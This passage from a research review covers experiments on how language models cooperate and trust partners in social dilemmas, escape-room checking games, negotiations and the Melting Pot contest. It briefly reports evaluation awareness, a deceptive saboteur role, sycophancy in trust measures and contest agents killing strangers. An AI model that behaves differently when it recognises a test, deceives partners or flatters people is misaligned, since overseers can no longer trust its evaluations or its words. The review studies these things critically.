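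Models with similar average cooperation rates can respond very differently to a partner's last move. Ministral 14B and GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated in 37.5% and 38.5% of moves against the same range of partners. But after a partner defected, Ministral cooperated 24.1% of the time and GPT-4.1 Mini only 5.6%, which makes Ministral much easier to exploit. Llama 3.3 70B rewarded defection, cooperating more often after a partner defected (22.2%) than after a partner cooperated (14.3%).

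Affonso sorts the models into types on this basis, and calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" because they hardly ever cooperate after a defection. But a strict Tit for Tat player never cooperates right after a defection either, and it is not a grudge-holder, because it cooperates again as soon as its partner does. Identifying a grudge would require looking at how a model responds when a partner that once defected starts cooperating again.

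The Gemini models' defection in the last round also lowers their rate of returning cooperation. If Gemini 3 Pro's partners cooperated about equally often in every round, leaving out round 10 would raise its rate from 77.5% to about 87%, close to the Claude models' rates. Before the final round, it may be nearly as reliable a partner as the Claude models.

### What happens when models play for their own points

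*CoopEval*, by Tewolde and colleagues, tests which rules would lead a self-interested model to cooperate. The prompt tells each model to maximise its own total points. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o, and Qwen3 30B. They played every possible combination of partners, including copies of themselves, three times.

Tewolde and colleagues used four social dilemmas:

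- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** the payoffs are the ones in the table near the start of this report (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection).
- **Traveler's Dilemma:** each player names a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that many points. Otherwise the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. Two players who name 5 get 5 each, but naming 4 against 5 earns 6, and the same temptation to undercut continues down to 2.
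- **Public goods game:** three players decide whether to contribute to a pot, which grows by half before they share it equally.
- **Trust game:** an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. If both cooperate, they get 10 each. If only the investor does, the partner gets 20 and the investor nothing.

In single rounds, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it cooperated about a fifth of the time. Among the other models, those without extended reasoning defected as consistently as those with it, which is further evidence that reasoning is not the main cause of defection.

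### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms to each game. All four are common in human life, and in theory each can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players.

With repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, and they see the last three rounds. With reputation, each player meets new partners every round and sees those partners' recent records. A fuller version also shows how the partner's earlier partners behaved.

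With mediation, a player can hand the decision to a mediator whose plan is public. Suppose the plan in a Prisoner's Dilemma is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. If the partner delegates, a player earns 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. If the partner defects, the player earns 1 either way. A selfish player therefore loses nothing by delegating instead of defecting.

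A contract changes the payoffs by making one player pay another. For example, two players might agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator pays that player 2 points. The cooperator then gets 2 instead of 0 and the defector gets 1 instead of 3, so a player earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the partner does. The models had to write the mediators' plans and the contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, all the players voted, and a contract took effect only if every player accepted it.

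The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The figures for single games come from rescaling the average points that Tewolde and colleagues report.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveler's Dilemma | Public goods | Trust | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single round) | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
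| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Contracts worked best on average, and they helped most in the public goods game, where repetition and reputation did little. One good proposal was often enough, and in the public goods game 94% of the proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as good for a player as free-riding, whatever the other players did. Mediation worked less well because GPT-4o and Qwen3 30B often failed to delegate, even when delegating was in their interest.

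Changing partners lowered the average payoff from 0.587 to 0.321 when players saw only a new partner's record, and the payoff fell further when they saw more of the history. A good record didn't help, because the models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record at all. They also punished partners that had defected, defecting against them 80–100% of the time. A record that shows only the partner's own moves makes this worse, because a player who punished a free-rider looks just like a free-rider. The fuller record should have made the difference clear, but the models seem to have handled the extra information badly.

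In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the models' payoffs changed surprisingly little when Tewolde and colleagues raised the chance of meeting again from 70% to 90%. When reputation was based on the partner's record alone, average points fell from 1.54 to 1.32, although a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiments, people with experience of the game cooperated far more when it was likely to continue. The two results are not strictly comparable, since theory allows cooperation in the models' game at any chance above one half. But they suggest that the models cooperate because a game is repeated, regardless of how long it is likely to last.

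### Selecting the models that earn most

People who deploy agents will tend to replace those that earn little with those that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with a population in which the six models start with equal shares. At each step, models that earn more than average gain share and the others lose it. After 1,000 steps without any mechanism, the average payoff had dropped from 0.072 to 0.021, because the more cooperative GPT-4o died out after earning less than the models that exploited it. The average payoff rose to 0.992 with repetition, 0.999 with contracts and 1.000 with mediation. They could not run the simulation for reputation, because partners keep changing and payoffs cannot be assigned to particular pairings.

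This result is encouraging because it means that competition for profit can favour cooperation under the right rules. But the simulation only changes the shares of six existing models and does not let anyone train a new one to exploit the others. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so a population that started with more defectors might not have reached cooperation.

A model can also lower its own score by being too generous. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody contributed. Qwen3 30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have had if everyone contributed fully. Both averages have large margins of error, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

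### Why the two studies disagree

Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in the first round of every cooperation game that Affonso ran with it, but it almost always defected in the single-round games in *CoopEval*.

The different scoring explains little of this. Affonso counts cooperative moves and Tewolde and colleagues count points, but in their Prisoner's Dilemma the average payoff on the scale from 0 to 1 equals the share of cooperative moves, because each cooperative move takes 1 point from the player and gives the partner 2. The six models together therefore cooperated in about 10% of moves in single rounds and 77% in repeated rounds, under the same instruction to maximise their own points. The prospect of further rounds can thus explain much of the difference.

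It probably can't explain all of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still cooperated in 32.2% of the last of Affonso's ten rounds, when no future rounds remained either. Affonso's prompt gives the rules, the history and the question, but doesn't tell the model what to aim for. Without a stated goal, a model may fall back on ordinary decency, or return a favour after nine rounds with the same partner. Affonso planned versions of the games with different stated goals but did not run them at scale, so the effect of the instruction is uncertain.

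Affonso's averages depend partly on the opponents, as the comparison of Opus and Haiku showed. But opponents can't explain the difference in first moves, because a model knows nothing about its opponent when it makes its first move.

Affonso's rates are closer to a measure of propensity, since they record what a model does when nobody gives it a goal. The *CoopEval* results better reflect capability, namely whether a model told to be selfish can recognize when cooperation benefits it. A model that defects in a single round under that instruction is only doing what its user asked.

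### Objections to games as evidence

Cecilia Elena Tilli argues in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that more Prisoner's Dilemma experiments are unlikely to help much. Tilli has four objections to using simulated dilemmas as evaluations, and would rather test the separate properties that make agents cooperate.

One objection is that the games are too simple to tell us about real situations, while more complex ones make it hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning. The *CoopEval* results support the concern about simple games. With repetition, the same models under the same instructions reached 0.77 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.36 in the Traveler's Dilemma, so results in even one simple game are a poor guide to results in another. Affonso's larger set of games helps, but all of them spell out the payoffs, whereas an agent at work has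 to find out who gains and who loses. The company game shows the problem with complexity, since its richer setting made it hard to tell a refusal from a lost request. To settle whether simple games are useful anyway, researchers would have to compare a model's play with its behaviour on real tasks.

Tilli also objects that models are highly sensitive to framing and have probably seen the classic games in their training data. Neutral labels remove only part of the framing. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, used them with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, and still found that play changed with the language of the prompt. In their public goods game, cooperation usually started higher in English than in Vietnamese and fell more slowly. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, multiplying every payoff by 0.1 or 10 also changed how some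 models played, although it doesn't change which choice is best. It is unclear whether larger payoffs made those models more or less cooperative, because the paper describes the payoffs as rewards in some places and penalties in others, and which option counts as cooperative depends on which description is correct.

Teo tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and found that a competitive framing led the smaller models to contribute more to a public good and the larger ones to contribute less. Teo's explanation is that only the larger models understood the framing. A cooperation rate measured with a single wording is therefore hard to interpret. Affonso mainly used one wording, as did Tewolde and colleagues.

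The evidence on training data is weaker. Labelling the actions with letters doesn't disguise a Prisoner's Dilemma from a model that recognises the payoffs, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that familiarity is one reason their models did best in that game. But when the games were repeated, the models did even better in a version of the trust game that Tewolde and colleagues believe nobody had tried with AI agents before, so familiarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

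A third objection is that a model may cooperate because it is bad at pursuing its own interests, and an observer could mistake this for goodwill. This does happen. The Qwen models in Teo's study generally kept contributing in a round that the prompt announced as the last, and the largest, with 32 billion parameters, did so at all but one randomness setting. That model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, so it responded to the type of game but did not work out what the final round meant. GPT-4o's cooperation in *CoopEval* looks similar. It sometimes identified the choice that was best for it and then picked at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable".

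The objection is weaker for newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always defected in single rounds when the prompt told it to maximise its points, so it can work out that defecting scores higher when no future round follows. An inability to work this out is therefore unlikely to explain its cooperation in some of Affonso's last rounds. Running the same model with and without a selfish instruction is a useful check, because a model that defects only when told to be selfish is able to defect but doesn't do so by default.

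Tilli's remaining objection concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Several studies that Tilli cites suggest that models behave differently when they recognise a test, and a list of payoffs for options J and F is easy to recognise as one. Neither Affonso nor Tewolde and colleagues measured evaluation awareness. Their results count against the simplest version of the objection, that every model cooperates when it recognises a test, since most of the models in *CoopEval* defected and cooperation in Affonso's study ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. But awareness could also lead a model to defect. If it takes the game for an economics exam question, it may give the textbook answer, which in a single Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect. An experimenter could look for this by presenting the same dilemma once as a game and once as an ordinary piece of work, and checking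 in each case whether the model's reasoning mentions a test.

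## Experiments on trust over repeated interaction

Trust in a particular partner appears as a change in behaviour as the partner's record grows. If you forward a new colleague's figures to a client without checking them, you may trust the colleague, or you may just be careless or in a hurry. If you checked everything for a month, found no mistakes and then stopped, the colleague's record is a more likely reason. Similarly, a single meeting shows only how cautious an AI model is with strangers. To observe trust in a particular partner, experimenters have to let the model meet the same partner many times and remember what happened, or show it the partner's record.

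### Trusting, being trustworthy and judging whom to trust

Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring Trust*, had pairs of Harvard students play a game in which one student, the sender, could give the other up to $15. The experimenters doubled the gift, and the recipient could return any amount. The amount sent measures how trusting the sender is. The amount returned for a gift of a given size measures how trustworthy the recipient is.

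Neither amount shows whether the sender is a good judge of people. Someone who sends $15 to everyone is very trusting but will lose money to every recipient who keeps it all. A good judge sends more to the people who will return more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which minimises the danger of relying on someone, from well-grounded trust, which eliminates it. A good record can justify trust but can't eliminate the danger, because a partner who has never failed may still fail next time.

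### Paying to check a teammate

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures behavioural trust, which is reliance on a partner shown by a choice that has a downside for the agent. Four agents, A to D, need a four-part password to escape from a room. Each agent has a simple arithmetic puzzle whose answer is one part of the password. For the other parts, the agent can see which agents have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself.

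In each round, an agent can pass, check a teammate's work or volunteer a password. Checking costs one of the agent's four coins and lets it solve the teammate's puzzle itself. A correct password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the agent that volunteered it. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random. An agent that escapes scores one point for each unspent coin, and an agent that dies scores nothing.

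Agents A, B and C are copies of the model being tested. D is a scripted partner whose right and wrong answers Chen fixes in advance. The other agents have to infer D's mistakes, for example when one of them checks D's puzzle and gets a different answer, or when a volunteer dies.

Some models check a lot no matter who they work with, so Chen compares each model with a memoryless version of itself, which reasons normally within a game but remembers nothing from earlier games. The ordinary version carries a running summary from one game to the next. If it checks less than the memoryless version after playing with a reliable D, Chen counts the difference as trust.

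Without memory, the three copies of Claude Opus 4.6 made a total of 4.86 checks per game. With memory and a D that was always right, they made 1.33, a reduction of 73%. The table gives the figures for all six models. Its last two columns show the share of checks that were on D. A share of 25% would mean that D got no special attention.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Reliable D | D wrong in game 1 only | Share on D, no memory | Share on D, after one failure |
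|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 26% | 22% |

The four larger models cut their checking by roughly 60–85% when D was reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash's checking barely changed. GPT-5.4-mini made fewer checks, but Chen's paper is inconsistent about whether that drop could be due to chance.

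### Trust in D, or familiarity with the game?

These totals include checks on A, B and C as well as on D. Opus's checks on D fell from about 1.2 per game to 0.2, so it did learn to check D less. But its checks on copies of itself also fell, from about 3.7 to 1.2, which accounts for most of the reduction. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely checked D even without memory, so over 90% of their reduction was in checks on their own copies.

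The models may have come to trust the whole team, since the copies were probably reliable too, or they may just have learned how the game usually goes. One Opus agent explained its choice by writing that earlier games "have established a perfectly reliable coordination pattern", which fits either explanation.

Chen replies that a model that was only learning to save coins would check equally little whatever D did. Opus, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked more when D had been wrong in the first game, so they were responding to D's record. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 2.20 checks per game with a reliable D and 2.19 after the early failure, so there is much weaker evidence that it checked less because it trusted D. Replacing D with a stranger after several games would help to separate the explanations, because familiarity with the game would carry over to the new teammate but trust in D would not.

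### After a failure

When D failed only in the first game, no trust had formed yet, but the failure could slow its growth. Opus averaged 2.11 checks in the later games, 2.75 fewer than without memory, and so kept 78% of the full reduction. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 2.76 checks, slightly more than without memory, so it lost the whole reduction.

To test how failures affect established trust, Chen had D answer correctly for three games and then fail in games 4 and 5. Opus averaged 2.51 checks per game, compared with 1.33 when D never failed, and Sonnet averaged 2.87, compared with 2.20. These averages cover all the games in which D was right, including the three before the failures, so they probably understate how much checking increased after the failures.

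The models also differed in which agents they checked. After a single early failure by D, GPT-5.1 made 48% of its checks on D, up from 7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made 28%, up from 3%. The two Claude models spread their checks over the whole team, including agents that had never been wrong. This difference depends on the number of failures, although Chen presents it as a difference in policy between the models. When D was wrong in both of the first two games, Opus made 53% of its later checks on D and Sonnet made 57%.

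Trust recovered more slowly than it formed. When a partner had a clean record, the models began checking it less within a few games. After a failure, they gradually checked D less as it kept answering correctly, but most did not return to their lowest level of checking within the 11 games.

Chen also found that two failures close together did more lasting damage to trust than two spread apart. When D failed in games 1 and 2, the share of checks on D was 53% for Opus and 57% for Sonnet. When D failed in games 1 and 5, it was 37% for Opus and 24% for Sonnet. Chen attributes this to a model remembering its partner as a short story, which two failures in a row turn into "D is unreliable".

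The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The models made nearly the same number of checks in both cases (2.23 and 2.27 per game for Opus, 2.13 and 2.11 for Sonnet), so the timing affected whom they checked but not how much. With failures in games 1 and 5, the average includes games 2 to 4, when D had failed only once, so suspicion would average lower even if every failure had the same effect. When the two failures were adjacent but came in games 4 and 5, Opus made only 27% of its checks on D, less than when the failures were spread apart, although that average includes three games before any failure. Comparing the same number of games after the second failure would be fairer.

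### The cost of never trusting

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which never learned to check less, had the lowest score in every condition. In the games with an unreliable D, it made 5.61 checks per game and its agents survived 43.8% of the time, compared with 1.87 checks and 84.4% survival for GPT-5.1. Wrong passwords caused 1% of the deaths among Flash's agents, and the other 99% occurred because nobody volunteered.

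Checking too much was associated with failing to decide, but the experiment doesn't show that lack of trust caused the indecision. Difficulty committing to an answer could cause both. A model could also score well without forming much trust. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 3.44 coins per agent with a reliable D, slightly more than Opus (3.39) and Sonnet (3.08), because it checked little from the start.

The best policy also depended on D. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.79 when D was reliable and 1.92 when D failed in the first two games, while Sonnet's score fell only from 3.08 to 2.71. These scores all come from one set of payoffs, in which indecision kills and a wrong password kills only the volunteer. If a wrong password killed the whole team, heavy checking might well be worthwhile.

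Chen ran each model only five times with a reliable D and ten times with each pattern of failures, so he treats comparisons between models as descriptive. The puzzles used one- and two-digit arithmetic, and D never reacted to what the others did. The method needs only a checking cost, a scripted partner and a version of the model without memory, so other researchers could easily repeat it with newer models and different payoffs.

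### When measures of trust disagree

Asking a model how much it trusts its partner would take even less work. *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the answers match what models do. It paired each of three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, with a copy of itself.

The experimenters tried to build trust in three ways. In one, the partner made friendly conversation for three turns. In another, the experimenters inserted a conversation they had written. In the third, they told the model in its system prompt that it already had a relationship with the partner, such as a long collaboration, and sometimes added a friendly conversation.

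They then measured trust in three ways and compared each result with the same model's answers without any trust-building:

- A questionnaire that psychologists use for close relationships, with 18 questions about whether the partner is dependable, predictable and worthy of faith.
- Investment games with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000, in which the model decided how much to entrust to the partner.
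- Persuasion, in which the partner argued against the model's usual answer to a contentious question, and the experimenters recorded whether the model changed its answer.

Every method of building trust made the models easier to persuade, even though the partner's argument was word for word the same with and without trust-building. The other measures often did not follow this pattern. DeepSeek-V3 hardly changed its questionnaire answers, but friendly conversation made it much easier to persuade. At higher stakes, attempts to build trust made DeepSeek-V3 invest less.

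Buyl and colleagues then compared the measures across about two dozen versions of the three methods. A version that raised one questionnaire scale tended to raise the others. Results were similarly consistent between investment games and between the two sets of persuasion questions. The correlations between the three kinds of measure, however, ranged from low to highly negative. For example, friendly conversation combined with a system prompt worked best for persuasion and worst for investment.

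This is a problem for construct validity, because two tests of the same property should give results that agree. When two tests of trust disagree, at least one of them measures something else, or the word "trust" covers several properties. Tests can also agree without measuring trust, especially if they have the same format. A model that tends to give a friend pleasant answers would score higher on all three questionnaire scales without being more willing to rely on anyone. Buyl and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire answers reflect sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Sycophancy could also make a model give in to an argument, so persuasion is not a pure measure of trust.

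Questionnaires have misled researchers about people too. Glaeser and colleagues asked their students standard survey questions, such as whether most people can be trusted. None of the ten general questions correlated significantly with how trusting the students were in the experiments. But an index of the answers had a correlation of 0.34 with how much money students returned, which measured their trustworthiness rather than their trust. Questions about past behaviour, such as how often a student lent money to friends, predicted trust better, with a correlation of 0.22 with the amount sent.

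The correlations in Buyl and colleagues' experiment compare ways of building trust, not models. They show that a method that raises one measure of trust often fails to raise another, but not that models with high questionnaire scores invest less than other models. The models also had only a friendly conversation or a claimed relationship to base their trust on, not a record they could check. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that models can be easy to win over, but it provides little evidence about how they respond to a partner's actual reliability.

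### Picking out the reliable peer

A model has to identify reliable partners before it can give them more weight. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) showed models four peers' answers to five past questions and asked the models to name the most trustworthy peer. One peer was always right and the other three were always wrong, but all four gave plausible arguments. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

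When the questions came from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the models named the right peer in 82–100% of cases. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash were right in 85–92.5% of cases, while two small Qwen 3 models were right in 40–52.5%, even after training on the task. The GPQA figures come from only 40 test cases.

The record didn't mark the past answers as right or wrong, so the models had to judge them using their own knowledge. This probably explains why the small models did worse on the harder questions. It also means that recognising a reliable peer depends partly on the kind of ability that headline scores measure. Peers in real teams would be harder to tell apart, because few are always right or always wrong.

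A model can recognise the reliable peer without relying on it. Zhou and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, to answer questions using the records and current answers of two peers. They then swapped the peers' roles, so that the one with the perfect record answered wrongly and the other answered correctly. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse after the swap. But when the peers showed their reasoning, Qwen's accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on maths problems, and rose from 86.5% to 89.2% on coding problems. Qwen had largely ignored the record and judged the current answers.

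Splitting the task in two changed this. The model first assessed the peers from their record alone, then answered the new question with that assessment in front of it. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini both named the reliable peer about 98% of the time. When that peer stayed reliable, Gemini answered 97.8% of the new questions correctly and GPT-5-mini 87.8%. When the roles were swapped, Gemini fell to 66.7% and GPT-5-mini only to 78.9%. Although the two models recognised reliability almost equally well, Gemini relied on its assessment far more, which helped when the record was a good guide and hurt when it wasn't.

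*The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds models saw in social dilemmas, from none to 80, and linked longer recall to weaker intentions to cooperate.

### Spotting the saboteur and still failing to agree

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, studied whether models can use trust to get better results. In their negotiation game, TASMAN, five parties discuss a project with five issues, such as budget and location, and four options for each issue, which makes 4⁵ = 1,024 possible deals. Each party has private scores for the options and needs a minimum total. A deal passes if four of the five parties accept it.

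One party wants no deal but pretends to be an ordinary negotiator. The other four are honest, but one or two of them have instructions to hold out for more than their minimum. Every game has 7 to 10 deals that all four honest parties could accept, and a deal needs only four votes, so the saboteur can't block one alone.

The same parties play 20 games. They don't see transcripts of earlier games, only the trust scores between 0 and 1 that they gave each other, which start at 0.5. The experimenters tried three ways of updating the scores:

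- In the beta reputation system, an older method for rating traders and other agents, the model reports good and bad behaviour and a formula does the rest. With g units of good evidence and b of bad, trust is (g + 1)/(g + b + 2), and older evidence counts for less. Three units of good evidence and one of bad give 4/6, or 0.67.
- With a rubric, the model rates each party on five measures, such as how often it voted no when a deal fell just one vote short. The new trust score is 0.7 times the old score plus 0.3 times the new rating, so a party at 0.5 that gets a rating of 0.1 drops to 0.38.
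- In the free-form version, the model chooses its own criteria and uses the same updating rule.

The main results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. In the games with two hard bargainers, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest trust score in 82.5–100% of assessments by the fifth game. Free-form judgement worked best for Gemini, followed by the reputation formula and then the rubric. The order was reversed for Grok.

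The table shows how often the parties reached a deal. Each range covers the three ways of updating trust.

| Model and setting | No trust scores | Scores only | Scores and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 41.0–46.5% | 50.5–53.5% |
| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 35.5–45.0% | 58.0–68.5% |
| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 47.0–53.0% | 45.0–50.5% |
| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 43.0–48.5% | 42.5–52.5% |

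Trust scores alone never produced a statistically significant improvement. With only ten series of games per condition, the test could easily miss a moderate effect, so Gemini's rise from 36.5% to as much as 48.5% may be real. Guidance on how to use the scores in proposals and votes clearly helped Grok, by up to 23 percentage points.

The agents needed informative trust scores as well as guidance on using them, so the guidance didn't work just by encouraging agreement. When Sarker and colleagues gave the same guidance but fixed every trust score at 0.5, agreement fell below the level without trust scores in three of the four settings. Random scores produced no significant change.

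### The trust–agreement gap

Sarker and colleagues call the unused value of trust the trust–agreement gap. The gap is the highest agreement rate a model could reach with its existing trust scores, under the best possible instructions for using them, minus the rate it actually reaches. Nobody can try every possible instruction, but if one raises the agreement rate, the gap is at least as large as that increase.

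To find such a minimum, they gave guided Grok agents the trust scores that Grok had formed without guidance. With one hard bargainer and the reputation formula, agreement rose from 35.5% to 66.0%, so the gap was at least 30.5 points. Without guidance, 64.5% of the games had ended with no deal, so better use of the same scores would have produced deals in 47% of them (30.5/64.5). When the guided agents also formed their own scores, agreement was only 2.5 points higher, at 68.5%, so nearly all of the gain came from using trust better rather than judging the other parties better. With two hard bargainers, the minimum was only 3.5 to 8 points, and the gap could have been zero.

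The voting rule explains many of the failures. A deal can pass with one rejection but not two, and the saboteur will almost certainly reject it, so one no vote from an honest party blocks it. In about 90% of Gemini's failed games with two hard bargainers, and up to 48% of Grok's, a deal that every honest party could have accepted was blocked this way. The honest party that voted no had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognized that its own vote was decisive in only 0.8% of cases.

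Some of these votes may reflect obedience more than lack of skill, because the hard bargainers were told to concede only after seeing evidence that the others would offer no more. Obedience isn't the whole explanation, because Grok's guided agents were also hard bargainers and still improved. Gemini disregarded its trust scores in 74–94% of these decisive rejections, compared with 10–16% for Grok, which is consistent with Gemini's smaller response to guidance.

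The choice of models limits how far the result generalises. Sarker and colleagues focused on Grok and Gemini partly because the reasoning versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini already reached deals in about 95% of games without trust scores, which left little room for trust to help.

### Responding to evidence and responding well

Recognising a reliable partner, being willing to rely on it and relying on it well are therefore different things to measure. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested the third with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They wrote 324 work scenarios with imperfect partners. In each, a model makes three decisions, such as whether to delegate a job, test a partner or pay for a backup. The prompt gives all the rules and costs, so the experimenters could calculate which choice had the lowest expected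 total cost.

GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5–81.5%. Many of their mistakes occurred even though they had taken the evidence into account. In one scenario, the best choice was a basic contract if the partner had succeeded and a performance-based contract if it had failed. Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash adjusted to the partner's record but paid for too much protection in both cases, choosing the performance-based contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure.

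Many models also bought tests that cost more than they saved. In one scenario, testing a partner cost 0.30 and reduced later expected losses by only 0.046, so it raised the total cost by about 0.25. Every model except Sol bought the test. Sonnet 5 tested in 29 of the 32 scenarios of this kind where testing cost more than it saved.

Sonnet 5 was much worse at learning about partners through ordinary work than through explicit audits. In a route-planning scenario, reserving the routes of two advisers cost slightly less at first than relying on one (1.837 against 1.860), but if the trip succeeded, the model wouldn't know which adviser had been right. Relying on one adviser gave clearer feedback and reduced the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681. Sonnet 5 chose the immediate saving in 14 of 15 scenarios with this kind of trade-off. Yet in seven matched scenarios where it could buy similar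 information as an explicit audit, it always did.

More accurate beliefs about a partner didn't reliably lead to better choices. In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also told the models the exact probabilities that their partners were reliable. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight but made five new ones. Because the prompts state every cost and rule, these scenarios test calculation as well as trust. A model might do better or worse if it had to estimate the costs itself.

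Chu and Huang conclude that how often a model checks does not adequately measure whether its trust is well calibrated. This also applies to Chen's escape room. Opus's drop from 4.86 checks to 1.33 shows that its behaviour changed with experience, but Chen didn't calculate how many checks would have been best. Scoring a model's judgement would require that number for both reliable and unreliable partners.

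## Estimating hidden abilities from contests with unfamiliar partners

Most studies of cooperation use one task and a few partners that the experimenter picked. In a contest, teams enter agents, and the organisers test them in dozens of situations with partners they have never met. The average score decides who wins but doesn't show which abilities an agent has, because different situations call for different abilities. One may require patience with a newcomer, and another a quick claim on empty land. To estimate an agent's abilities, analysts label what each situation demands and see which demands go with lower scores.

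### From results to abilities

Suppose each task demands a single ability, at a level labelled in advance. A simple model gives the chance of success as σ(ability − demand), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function used in item response theory. An agent with ability 3 facing a demand of 4 would succeed with probability 1/(1 + e¹), or about 27%. At demands of 1, 2 and 3, its chances would be about 88%, 73% and 50%.

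An analyst can use the model to estimate an agent's ability from its results. If the agent's success rates at the four levels are close to 88%, 73%, 50% and 27%, its ability is probably about 3. Ordinary item response theory needs answers from many test-takers to estimate how hard each question is. When difficulty labels are made in advance, one agent's results can be enough to estimate its ability.

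The model also shows how a headline score can mislead. With no change in ability, this agent would score 88% on a benchmark of level-1 tasks and 27% on one of level-4 tasks.

### Tasks that need several abilities

Few social tasks depend on only one ability. Suppose a negotiation requires level 2 in calculation and level 4 in persuasion, and an agent is at level 5 in calculation and level 1 in persuasion. The agent exceeds the calculation requirement by 3 levels and falls short of the persuasion requirement by 3.

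If a strength can offset a weakness, perhaps because well-judged offers need little selling, the analyst can average the two margins. The average is 0, which gives the agent a 50% chance of success. If the weaker ability alone determines the outcome, the shortfall of 3 gives a chance of about 5%. Multiplying the separate chances for the two abilities (95% and 5%) gives nearly the same result.

The choice of rule also changes the abilities an analyst infers. If the agent wins half of these negotiations and its calculation ability is known to be 5, its persuasion ability must be 1 under the averaging rule but 4 under the weakest-ability rule.

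### The Melting Pot contest

Melting Pot is a collection of simulated worlds in which groups of agents interact, each with its own interests. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition that used four of these worlds. Most of the entries, none of which were language models, learned by trial and error from rewards, and some followed rules that people had written.

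In Clean Up, for example, seven players eat apples, which grow only while someone keeps a river clean. Cleaning brings no direct reward, so each player would rather leave it to the others. In Territory: Rooms, nine players claim walls and can eliminate one another.

Entrants could practise in the worlds as much as they liked, but not with the unfamiliar agents their own agents would meet in the final. In some scenarios the entrant's agents were the majority and had to deal with a few visitors, which might be free-riders. In others they were the minority and had to adapt to the majority's habits, such as taking turns to clean. An entry's score was the average reward of its own agents, scaled so that 0 was the worst baseline and 1 the best. The final used 51 new scenarios, and eight of the 23 teams scored above 1.

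The organisers had defined cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote everyone's welfare. The score did not include the strangers' welfare, and teams with high scores often left the strangers badly off. In one recorded game, two agents from the same entry killed the only stranger and then shared the territory peacefully.

### How the winning entry worked

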